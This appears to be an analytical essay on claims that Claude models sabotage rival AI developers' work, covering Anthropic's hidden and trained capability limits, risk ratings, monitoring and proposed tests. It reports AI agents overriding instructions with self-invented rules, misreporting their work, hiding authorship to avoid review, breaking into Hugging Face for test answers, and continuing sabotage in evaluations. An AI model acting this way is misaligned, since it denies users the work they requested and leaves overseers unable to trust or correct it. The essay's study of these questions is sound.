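On the day of the release, Lambert asked why Anthropic didn't have a classifier that openly downgraded requests about AI research. Anthropic then introduced one. In a later note to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert praised the quick change but wrote that it didn't fully repair the broken trust. Someone who thinks the company might hide a limit again can't take the absence of a notice as proof that no limit has been applied.

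The objection to having any limit became slightly stronger, because the visible version catches more harmless work. *Open platforms beat power plays*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, objects that Anthropic still refuses to let AI researchers use its latest capabilities. It compares this to a hypothetical Microsoft ban on writing competing software with its tools, or a Google ban on using its search engine to research rival ones. The comparison works well for a university group or a small start-up, but less well if Claude can speed up the building of dangerous systems, which a search engine does much less directly.

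The hardest complaint to answer is that a competitor had set the limit. Anthropic had confidentially filed for its stock listing just over a week before the release, and anything that slowed its rivals helped its business. It called the measures "competitive use safeguards" in one heading of the system card. The limit also applied regardless of a customer's safety record, so a rival with better safeguards than Anthropic's would have got the same weak answers as a reckless one.

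Anthropic could answer Howard's objection by letting an outside body decide which requests to restrict, or by accepting a similar limit on itself. It does wait 14 days before letting a new model work on its successors, but this is only a partial answer because the limit on everyone else has no end date.

### Claude's apparent distress

The revised card still describes the hidden version in one place, a section on model welfare, the question of whether an AI system could have experiences that matter morally. Anthropic reported that early prototypes of the safeguards had led to apparent distress in Mythos 5 by making its reasoning fail repeatedly. The company compared this with "answer thrashing", a problem it had seen in an earlier model. It then tracked signs of distress in the model's writing and internal activity, and found that the version of the safeguards it launched did not increase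 them.

Anthropic also gave Claude models internal documents describing the plan and then interviewed them about it. Mythos 5 raised several concerns. Anthropic said it had resolved the central ones before launch, and that Mythos 5 preferred the later, visible version but still had some concerns about it.

It's unclear how much the model's stated preferences reveal about any experiences it might have. Anthropic noted that Mythos 5 was unusually sceptical of its own reports and repeatedly asked researchers to check them against other evidence.

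The reasoning failures also matter to customers. Anthropic had written that Claude would still respond helpfully, only less effectively, and it never said that Claude would plant errors. But the prototypes show that interfering with a model's internal workings can damage its reasoning, not just make it less forthcoming. Customers can look elsewhere if an answer is vague, but they may build on one that is confident and flawed. Anthropic presumably fixed the worst of this before launch, since it reported no increase in distress, but that measure doesn't count the launched version's mistakes.

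### The limits trained into Fable 5.2

By November Anthropic was using another method. According to Playtech's *AI-ul Claude ar strica intenționat munca utilizatorilor, dar Anthropic neagă categoric*, the company acknowledges that it used training to limit some abilities of Fable 5.2 that could speed up AI development. Anthropic says in the model's documentation that this doesn't affect ordinary programming.

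A limit trained into the model applies to every user, with no need for a classifier to pick out suspicious requests and no point at which a notice could appear. Help Net Security describes visible blocks in Fable 5.2 only for cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) highlights the same two areas. This would fit a switch from visible blocks to trained limits for AI development, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic dropped the visible ones.

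Whether this brings back the secrecy of June depends on what the training did. If it removed a skill, Fable 5.2 is weaker in one respect, and customers can read about that before they buy. If it taught the model to hold back a skill it still has, the result is closer to the original hidden limit, because the user asks for the model's best work and gets something less. A user would find it hard to tell which had happened.

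The disclosure partly supports thezvi's suspicion that Anthropic weakened the model before release to stay below a threshold in its safety framework. It makes deliberate weakening more plausible but doesn't show why Anthropic would have done it, since the same training would also hold back rivals.

Howard's objection also applies here. Anthropic already had a stronger internal model when it released Fable 5.2, so its own researchers didn't have to rely on the limited one.

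### The accusations of November 2026

On 24 November the AI developer Pietro Schirano posted that Claude models try to sabotage research "at every stage". The post received nearly 3 million views, according to *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (Sanjit, 2026). Schirano also made a tool called DoNotSabotage, which redirects work meant for Claude to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Google's Gemini Neon.

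Three days later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* described the hidden limits from June as if they were still in force. The article looked official and would have given readers a reason to believe Schirano.

The same day, a developer who posts as Astropulse compared two models for generating pixel art. The one Claude had helped build still produced broken images after 24,000 training steps, while the one built with Gemini Neon produced clean images after 4,000. Astropulse said Claude had ignored explicit instructions, slowed the training and given the model too few high-resolution examples, although all the tests passed. Astropulse then had Neon audit other projects and said removing Claude's changes made them run 1.6 times as fast.

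Jake Kozloski, who runs the matchmaking company Keeper, asked Neon to check Keeper's code for sabotage by Claude. Neon reported that Claude had added rules to ignore members' preferences about skin tone and had deliberately damaged a model for estimating IQ. Kozloski then published a timeline, which Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) sets out:

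| Date | What happened, according to Keeper |
|---|---|
| 15 October | An engineer told Claude to test every preference about looks, including skin tone. |
| 20 October | Keeper's machine-learning lead said to keep all of them unless they hurt accuracy, and Claude agreed. Within two hours, helper agents working for Claude had set aside ethnicity as a "protected trait" and then skin tone. |
| 22 October | Claude told the engineer that the skin-tone preferences would stay. Hours later, a review agent wrote that a human should decide, but another agent deleted them. Claude reported that it had fixed "two real problems". |
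| 19 November | Claude drafted a message saying that every preference was in. Eleven minutes later, it noted that one in seven members in a sample had no usable preferences about looks. |
| 20 November | A different agent applied the same rule to a new task. |

Keeper said about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences completely. Some lost more than skin tone, because the code discarded the whole preference if any part of it mentioned skin tone. A member who had asked for light skin and blue eyes lost the preference for blue eyes too.

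### Anthropic's denial

Edwin Arbus, of Anthropic's communications team, replied that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work". He admitted that the company had secretly limited some AI research for two days in June, which he called a mistake. He blamed some of the new complaints on too much caution. Playtech reports him as saying that during long tasks Claude can stick to rules it has made up, and that Anthropic has seen this in its own projects.

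The denial covers only training for sabotage. It doesn't rule out a model damaging someone's work without that training, a possibility that safety testers study separately. The denial is also consistent with the limits in Fable 5.2, because Anthropic distinguishes between limiting what a model can do and secretly damaging a project.

Anthropic has an interest in denying the charge, and it had hidden a limit from users five months earlier. But it had disclosed that limit in its system card. A LessWrong reader suggested at the time that keeping the policy entirely secret would have alienated some of Anthropic's researchers and done far more damage if one of them had exposed it. A secret sabotage programme in November would carry the same risk.

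### What the cases can show

Schirano's claim is the hardest to assess. He says Claude models admit a mistake when he confronts them but don't explain it properly. Drew Breunig, founder of Cmpnd, pointed out that such an admission isn't evidence, because a chatbot may accept blame and apologise even when its original decision was justified.

Astropulse's comparison is more concrete, but it covers only one run with each model. A second attempt at a project often goes better because the developer has learned from the first. The two programs may also have differed in design, and a training step may involve more work in one than in the other. The 1.6-fold speedup is a useful measure of how inefficient some of the code was, but inefficient code is common, so it is weak evidence of intent.

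People who post about such failures are also not a random sample. Suppose 100,000 developers use Claude for machine learning in a given month, and ordinary mistakes ruin a project for one in 100 of them. A thousand developers then have a project that looks deliberately wrecked, and posts from a handful of them are enough for a viral story. After June, more of the thousand would suspect sabotage.

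A further weakness of both audits is that Gemini Neon belongs to Google, a competitor of Anthropic's, although there's no evidence that this affected its answers. Kozloski also said he simply told Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code. This is the larger problem, because an AI model asked to find sabotage may describe ordinary faults as sabotage.

How much this matters depends on how often the auditor raises a false alarm. Suppose one codebase in 100 contains sabotage, and the auditor reports it in 90% of those cases. If the auditor also reports sabotage in half of all clean codebases, a positive report raises the chance of sabotage from 1% to less than 2%. If it reports sabotage in only 1% of clean codebases, the chance rises to almost 50%. Neither Astropulse nor Kozloski is known to have tested Neon on clean code first.

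Kozloski's timeline is much better evidence than the audit, even though Neon summarised it, because it rests on dated logs, messages and code. If it is accurate, Claude's agents overrode a clear instruction and Claude then gave people false reports about it. Arbus's explanation fits the override well, since one agent invented a rule about protected traits and others picked it up. It fits the false reports less well. The agent that wrote them may not have known what another had deleted, but a customer needs accurate reports whatever the reason.

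None of this suggests an attack on a competitor. Keeper is a dating service, the disputed rule concerned ethnicity and skin tone, and the code lists Claude Opus 5.5, not Fable 5.2, as its co-author. Astropulse's case is closer to AI development, but a small model for pixel art is very different from a frontier language model.

A fourth possibility, besides sabotage, overcaution and ordinary mistakes, is that training a model to be worse at building frontier AI might also make it worse at related work, such as training a small image model. Anthropic says ordinary programming is unaffected, but Astropulse's project falls between ordinary programming and frontier research. This would explain some of the complaints without anyone intending to harm the people who made them, provided those people were using Fable 5.2.

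### A test that could settle it

A good test would give Claude the same tasks many times and change only one thing at a time. The tasks would include work on frontier language models, work on small machine-learning models, and ordinary programming of similar difficulty. The instructions would describe the customer as a rival AI lab in some runs and as a university or a hobbyist in others. Several tasks would involve sensitive information such as ethnicity. Models from other companies would do all the same tasks.

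Each explanation predicts a different result:

| Explanation | What the test would find |
|---|---|
| Sabotage of competitors | More faults when the customer is a rival lab, even though the task is the same |
| A trained limit that spills over | More faults in machine learning than in ordinary programming, whoever the customer is, and a bigger gap than in other companies' models |
| Overcaution | Faults mainly in tasks with sensitive information, where Claude leaves out something the customer asked for |
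| Ordinary mistakes | Similar faults whoever the customer is, and in other companies' models too |

The people who grade the work shouldn't know which model produced it or who the customer was supposed to be. They should also compare what Claude says it did with what it did, since the false reports were the most worrying part of the Keeper case. The test needs far more runs than Astropulse's comparison, which had one in each group. If Claude normally fails 20% of the tasks, it would take about 290 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30%.

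Two obstacles would remain. First, Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than other recent Claude models did, so they might behave better in a test than on a real project. Using real projects from volunteers would reduce this problem. Second, only Anthropic has the model without its trained limits. METR had access to an early version, and an outside evaluator with similar access to both versions could measure directly how far the limits spread beyond frontier research.

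No published test does this for Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5. The closest is one by the UK's AI Security Institute on four earlier models, which Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research* summarises. The institute gave each model AI safety research to do and an opportunity to undermine it quietly. None of the four did so unprompted. When the institute placed the models partway through an act of sabotage, Claude Mythos Preview continued it 7% of the time. But the test covered safety research rather than work on a competitor's products, and Anthropic has since released several models, including the one whose abilities it deliberately limited.

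## Whether models act against rival developers themselves

Anthropic's staff chose to put the hidden limits into Fable 5. A model might also damage a rival's work without anyone telling it to, because it picked up a loyalty or some other goal in training. Anthropic has assessed this risk since October 2025 for cases where another AI developer uses Claude in its research.

### How Claude could damage a rival's research

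Anthropic (2025) first described the risk in a pilot report on Claude Opus 4. The company listed nine ways a model's own actions could make a later catastrophe more likely. One was sabotaging research at other developers with the resources to train frontier models.

Most of the ways Claude could harm Anthropic would also work at a rival. If the rival uses Claude to write training examples for its next model, Claude could include some that teach the new model to misbehave in certain situations. If Claude runs the rival's safety experiments, it could alter a few results so that a dangerous model looks safe. It could also put less effort into safety work, and the rival might only notice that the research was going slowly.

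In its assessment, Anthropic counts only harm that raises the risk of catastrophe. If Claude made a competitor's chatbot slightly worse and the competitor lost some customers, that would be unfair competition, but Anthropic would not count it.

The danger Anthropic could least rule out in 2025 was that Opus 4 would harm Anthropic itself by leaking the company's confidential information. A model strongly loyal to its maker would be unlikely to do that.

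### How the ratings changed

Anthropic rates each factor that reduces a risk as weak, moderate or strong. For sabotage at other developers, it gave these ratings:

| Assessment | Claude probably has no motive | Rivals make limited use of Claude | Someone would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Opus 4 | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| February 2026, Opus 4.6 | Moderate | Weak | Moderate |
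| June 2026, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |

In 2025 Anthropic expected rivals to use Claude mostly for testing and small casual jobs. By February 2026, it expected major technology companies, including some frontier developers, to use Opus 4.6 substantially. The main protection left was the ban in Anthropic's terms of service, which is hard to enforce because of customers' privacy.

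The rating went back up in June because Fable 5's new limits gave rivals less reason to use it for frontier research. The limits were meant to avoid helping rivals, but they also reasonably count as protecting them from Claude, since Claude can't sabotage research it takes no part in. The drawback for a rival that wanted Claude's help is that it gets less of it.

The lower rating for monitoring is harder to explain, because Anthropic gave almost the same reasons both times. It said that it sees much less of what Claude does at other companies, but that those companies would probably notice suspicious reasoning or clumsy actions. In February it rated monitoring moderate for AI developers and weak for governments, though its reasoning for the two was nearly identical. In June it rated both weak, so it may have been correcting an inconsistency. It also found Mythos 5's written reasoning denser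 and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, which would make monitoring less effective.

### How little Anthropic tested

The rating for motive was the same in all three assessments, and so was the evidence about how Claude would behave at a rival developer. Each time, Anthropic relied on "a few very lightweight assessments" from its automated behavioural audit, in which an AI system puts the model through simulated conversations and tasks. Anthropic concluded that Claude's behaviour wouldn't change in important ways at another developer, but didn't report how many tests it ran or how often Claude misbehaved.

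In February Anthropic added that Claude models tended to view Anthropic and its leaders more positively than other frontier developers, and it repeated the finding in June. Both times it called the evidence anecdotal and judged that the preference didn't amount to a tendency to sabotage anyone.

Other results in the June system card make light tests less reassuring. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 said more often than earlier models that it was being tested, so it might behave better in an audit than when a customer is using it. When outside testers placed the model partway through an attempt to compromise research, it continued the attempt more often than earlier models did. Anthropic didn't consider this actively dangerous because Mythos 5 hadn't started the sabotage itself, but in long projects one agent often takes over another's unfinished work.

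### The August assessment and its reviewers

In August 2026 Anthropic organised its argument differently. For each type of misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims or reasoning that its developer would object to, it considered three quantities:

- the probability that the misalignment occurs
- the expected harm if it does
- the share of that harm that nobody prevents

The risk is the product of these three numbers. Anthropic argued that the last number is low for Claude's use inside the company, because a model would probably need many attempts to do serious damage and monitoring would catch at least one.

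This argument is weaker at a rival, where Anthropic doesn't control the monitoring. Suppose a model makes 20 separate attempts. If monitoring has a 10% chance of catching each one, it has an 88% chance of catching at least one. If the chance per attempt is only 2%, the overall chance falls to 33%. A rival that caught an attempt might also keep quiet about it, leaving other customers exposed.

Anthropic judged that outsiders' use of Claude was less likely to cause catastrophic harm than Anthropic's own use, because outsiders use Claude less and with more caution. But it thought someone was only "somewhat likely" to prevent such harm from outsiders' use, compared with "likely" for most kinds of harm from its own use.

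According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic also raised its overall estimate of misalignment risk from very low to low, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The rating covers all the ways a model might cause a catastrophe, so the increase doesn't mean Anthropic had found new evidence of hostility to rivals.

Outside reviewers have checked Anthropic's reasoning more than Claude's behaviour. METR reviewed the 2025 pilot with access to the redacted passages, and METR (2026) is based on an unredacted copy of a report on sabotage by Opus 4.6. This access matters because in February Anthropic removed some of the public text about other developers to protect its intellectual property.

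The review of the August assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was lighter and relied solely on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarises METR as doubting the method but agreeing that the risk is low.

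thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that Anthropic concentrates on models that intend harm and neglects those that cause it while pursuing something else. thezvi also doubts that Anthropic would notice sabotage, since it found its own models' break-ins at real organisations only after events at OpenAI prompted it to search old records.

### Do models favour their makers?

Favouritism is easier to measure than sabotage. In 2025 Steven Lehr and colleagues sent about 20,000 queries to four widely used language models. In word-association tasks, the models mostly paired positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives rather than with competitors'.

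The preference vanished when the researchers used the models through an API, where the models often didn't know which model they were. When the researchers told a model that it was a competitor's, it began to favour the competitor. A model's preference therefore seems to depend on which model it thinks it is, and a rival might be able to remove the preference with a single instruction.

In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues tested AI models as judges by comparing their judgements with people's. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and an early version of Claude gave its own a win rate about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, and the researchers thought they had too little data to be sure that any of the models favoured itself.

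One possible reason is that models prefer writing that resembles their own. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found in 2024 that GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those written by people and other models 73.5% of the time. Models they trained to recognise their own writing better also favoured it more.

A model can also prefer its own answers because they are better. To separate quality from bias, Evangelia Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2025) used more than 5,000 answers that human experts had also graded. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored their own answers too highly. They also favoured answers from other models in their own families, which is the closest of these results to a model favouring its developer.

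A model that favors answers from its own company's models may not be showing loyalty. Models from one company often write alike, so it may just prefer their style. Swapping the labels on the answers would help to separate loyalty from a preference for style. If Claude gives an answer 8.0 points when it thinks Claude wrote it and 7.6 when it thinks GPT did, the name accounts for 0.4 points. Any preference that remains when the labels are removed must come from the text.

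Anthropic runs its own self-preference evaluation, which the Fable 5 system card includes among the checks on whether Anthropic's assessment of the model is reliable. If a Claude model grades another Claude model too leniently, Anthropic may underestimate its models' faults. This leniency could also distort comparisons with other companies' models, which Anthropic says behave worse than Mythos 5.

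There is less evidence on how models describe their makers' controversies. One known case came from an instruction, not from training. In February 2025, users discovered that xAI had told Grok 3 to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed the instruction and said an employee had added it without approval.

A model that praises its maker may not be inclined to damage anyone else's work, but a small bias in its grading could affect a rival that trains on the grades. If Claude consistently gave higher marks to answers that sounded like Claude, the rival's model would learn to sound like Claude, even where its original answers were just as good.

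### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the best-known case of AI models attacking another AI company, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. The break-in took considerable skill, and it was reckless because the models attacked a real company to improve their scores.

The attack on Hugging Face doesn't show that OpenAI's models wanted to harm a competitor. They would have had the same reason to attack a university or a bank that held the answers. A model with a commercial motive could have tried to corrupt the free models that Hugging Face hosts, which people can use instead of OpenAI's. That would have been much better evidence of hostility than a search for answers. OpenAI didn't benefit commercially, since it had to pause some of its work and defend itself against claims that its models had reached the "critical" level of danger.

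Anthropic's models have also broken into other organisations' systems. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, all in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left it online. Unlike in the Hugging Face case, the models had been told that their targets weren't real.

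That makes Claude's conduct easier to understand but may not fully explain it. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, in a list of criticisms that thezvi discusses, says Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and later retreated from that claim.

In a separate incident, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute later replayed the scenario and reported in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often. So a model may attack people with whom it has no conflict, even when it has been told that they are real.

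Models can act against copies of themselves. Anthropic observed several agents running Mythos 5 in what it called a "multiagent turf war". The agents shared resources and used aggressive tactics against one another to finish their assigned mathematics problems. Loyalty to a company can't explain the conflict, because they all came from the same maker.

Recklessness of this kind could damage a rival's research without any plan to do so. Mythos 5 told Anthropic's own staff that it had tested some work end to end when it hadn't, and it tried to pass off its code as a person's to avoid a second review. A competitor that discovered the same behaviour might reasonably suspect sabotage, but it would need to know how often Claude does such things at Anthropic before concluding that Claude was treating it differently.

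### Would a model obey an order to attack a rival?

A developer could also tell its model to act against a competitor. Anthropic's constitution for general-access Claude models, published in January 2026, says Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. It compares this to an employee refusing to break competition law.

Under the constitution, Claude must never help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the economy or the military. In lesser cases, Claude is supposed to judge whether someone is gaining power openly and through a fair process, and whether that power remains subject to checks such as courts and elections. Claude is also supposed to assess Anthropic's conduct as candidly as anyone else's.

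An order to break into a rival's systems would clearly fail these tests, while an order to stop selling to a rival would usually pass, since companies can normally choose their customers. Secretly weakening the answers a rival receives falls in between, because Anthropic can withhold its help but would be deceiving a customer by hiding it. A model's refusal might not prevent this, because two of the methods Anthropic listed for the hidden limits in Fable 5 would have changed the model's internal workings and didn't need its agreement.

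OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority and puts some rules above anything OpenAI, a developer or a user can write in a message to the model. The model must not take illegal actions or pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal of its own. OpenAI also promises not to let anyone use its models to undermine human autonomy or participation in civic life.

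OpenAI's rules would forbid a model from hacking a competitor. But the versions published in 2025 have no passage as direct as Anthropic's about refusing to help the developer itself gain illegitimate power. In both cases, the company that might give such an order also writes the rules and trains the model to follow them.

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should stop helping if it thinks Anthropic is guilty of extreme misconduct, but even then it should not lie, sabotage the company's work or resist retraining. These limits are meant to protect people in case Claude is wrong about Anthropic. If Claude is right, however, Anthropic could respond to its refusal by training a more obedient version.

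Someone planning an attack on a rival could start with a model that is less likely to refuse. Anthropic's February risk assessment covered a variant of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals, and labs routinely switch off cyber safeguards to test what their models can do. The attacker could also divide the job so that no agent's task revealed the overall purpose. One agent might map a company's suppliers, another look for faults in software, and a third draft emails.

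### Tests of whether models follow their rules

Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested whether 16 models from six developers followed more than 100 statements about how they should behave. Using the developers' own models as judges, they found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. This was a fairly generous test, because a judge from the same developer might misinterpret a statement in the same way as the model being tested, or grade that model too leniently.

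To find difficult cases, Jifan Zhang and colleagues generated over 300,000 scenarios the same year in which a model had to trade one value against another, and gave them to 12 models. The models disagreed substantially in more than 70,000 of them. OpenAI's models broke the company's Model Spec much more often in the scenarios with the most disagreement. An order to hold back a dangerous rival could easily produce similar disagreement, because it sets safety against honesty and fair competition.

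Anthropic also tests how well Claude follows its constitution and reports the results in its system cards. None of these tests shows what happens when a lab orders its own model to attack a competitor and keeps changing the instructions or the model until the model complies.

*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, includes the closest experiment to a model working inside a rival company. The study tested 16 models from several developers in jobs at fictional companies. In one scenario, a model could leak its employer's confidential blueprint to another company whose goals were closer to the model's own. Models from all the developers leaked information in at least some runs.

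The study shows that current training methods don't reliably prevent a model from betraying the company it works for. But the researchers deliberately created a conflict between the model's goal and its employer's, and left the model few ways to resolve it. They didn't test whether a model would leak secrets to its own maker without being given a reason.

### The missing tests inside rival labs

The most useful evidence would come from outsiders who could watch one lab's model do real research at another. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came closest. In that pilot, METR assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to see whether they could start operating without permission. It did not test whether a model treats its maker's competitors worse.

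Testing a model from outside may not reveal a hidden goal. In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden goal and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, failed. A competitor using Claude has much the same access as the fourth team.

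Unlike Anthropic, a rival has a full record of the work Claude did for the rival. An evaluator could compare that work with Claude's work on similar tasks at Anthropic. If Claude sabotaged one task in 1,000 and reviewers recognised half of those cases, they would need to examine about 6,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

Both companies would have to agree to this, and each has reason to hesitate. The rival would have to reveal its research and perhaps admit that it had broken Anthropic's terms, while Anthropic would be letting a competitor look for evidence against it. An evaluator that both trusted could keep the research secret and publish only the fault rates, and Anthropic could promise not to penalise the rival for work covered by the test.

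Until someone does this, a lab can limit its exposure by having people or another company's model check Claude's most important work. It can also leave its name out of Claude's instructions, though Claude may still recognise the lab from its code.
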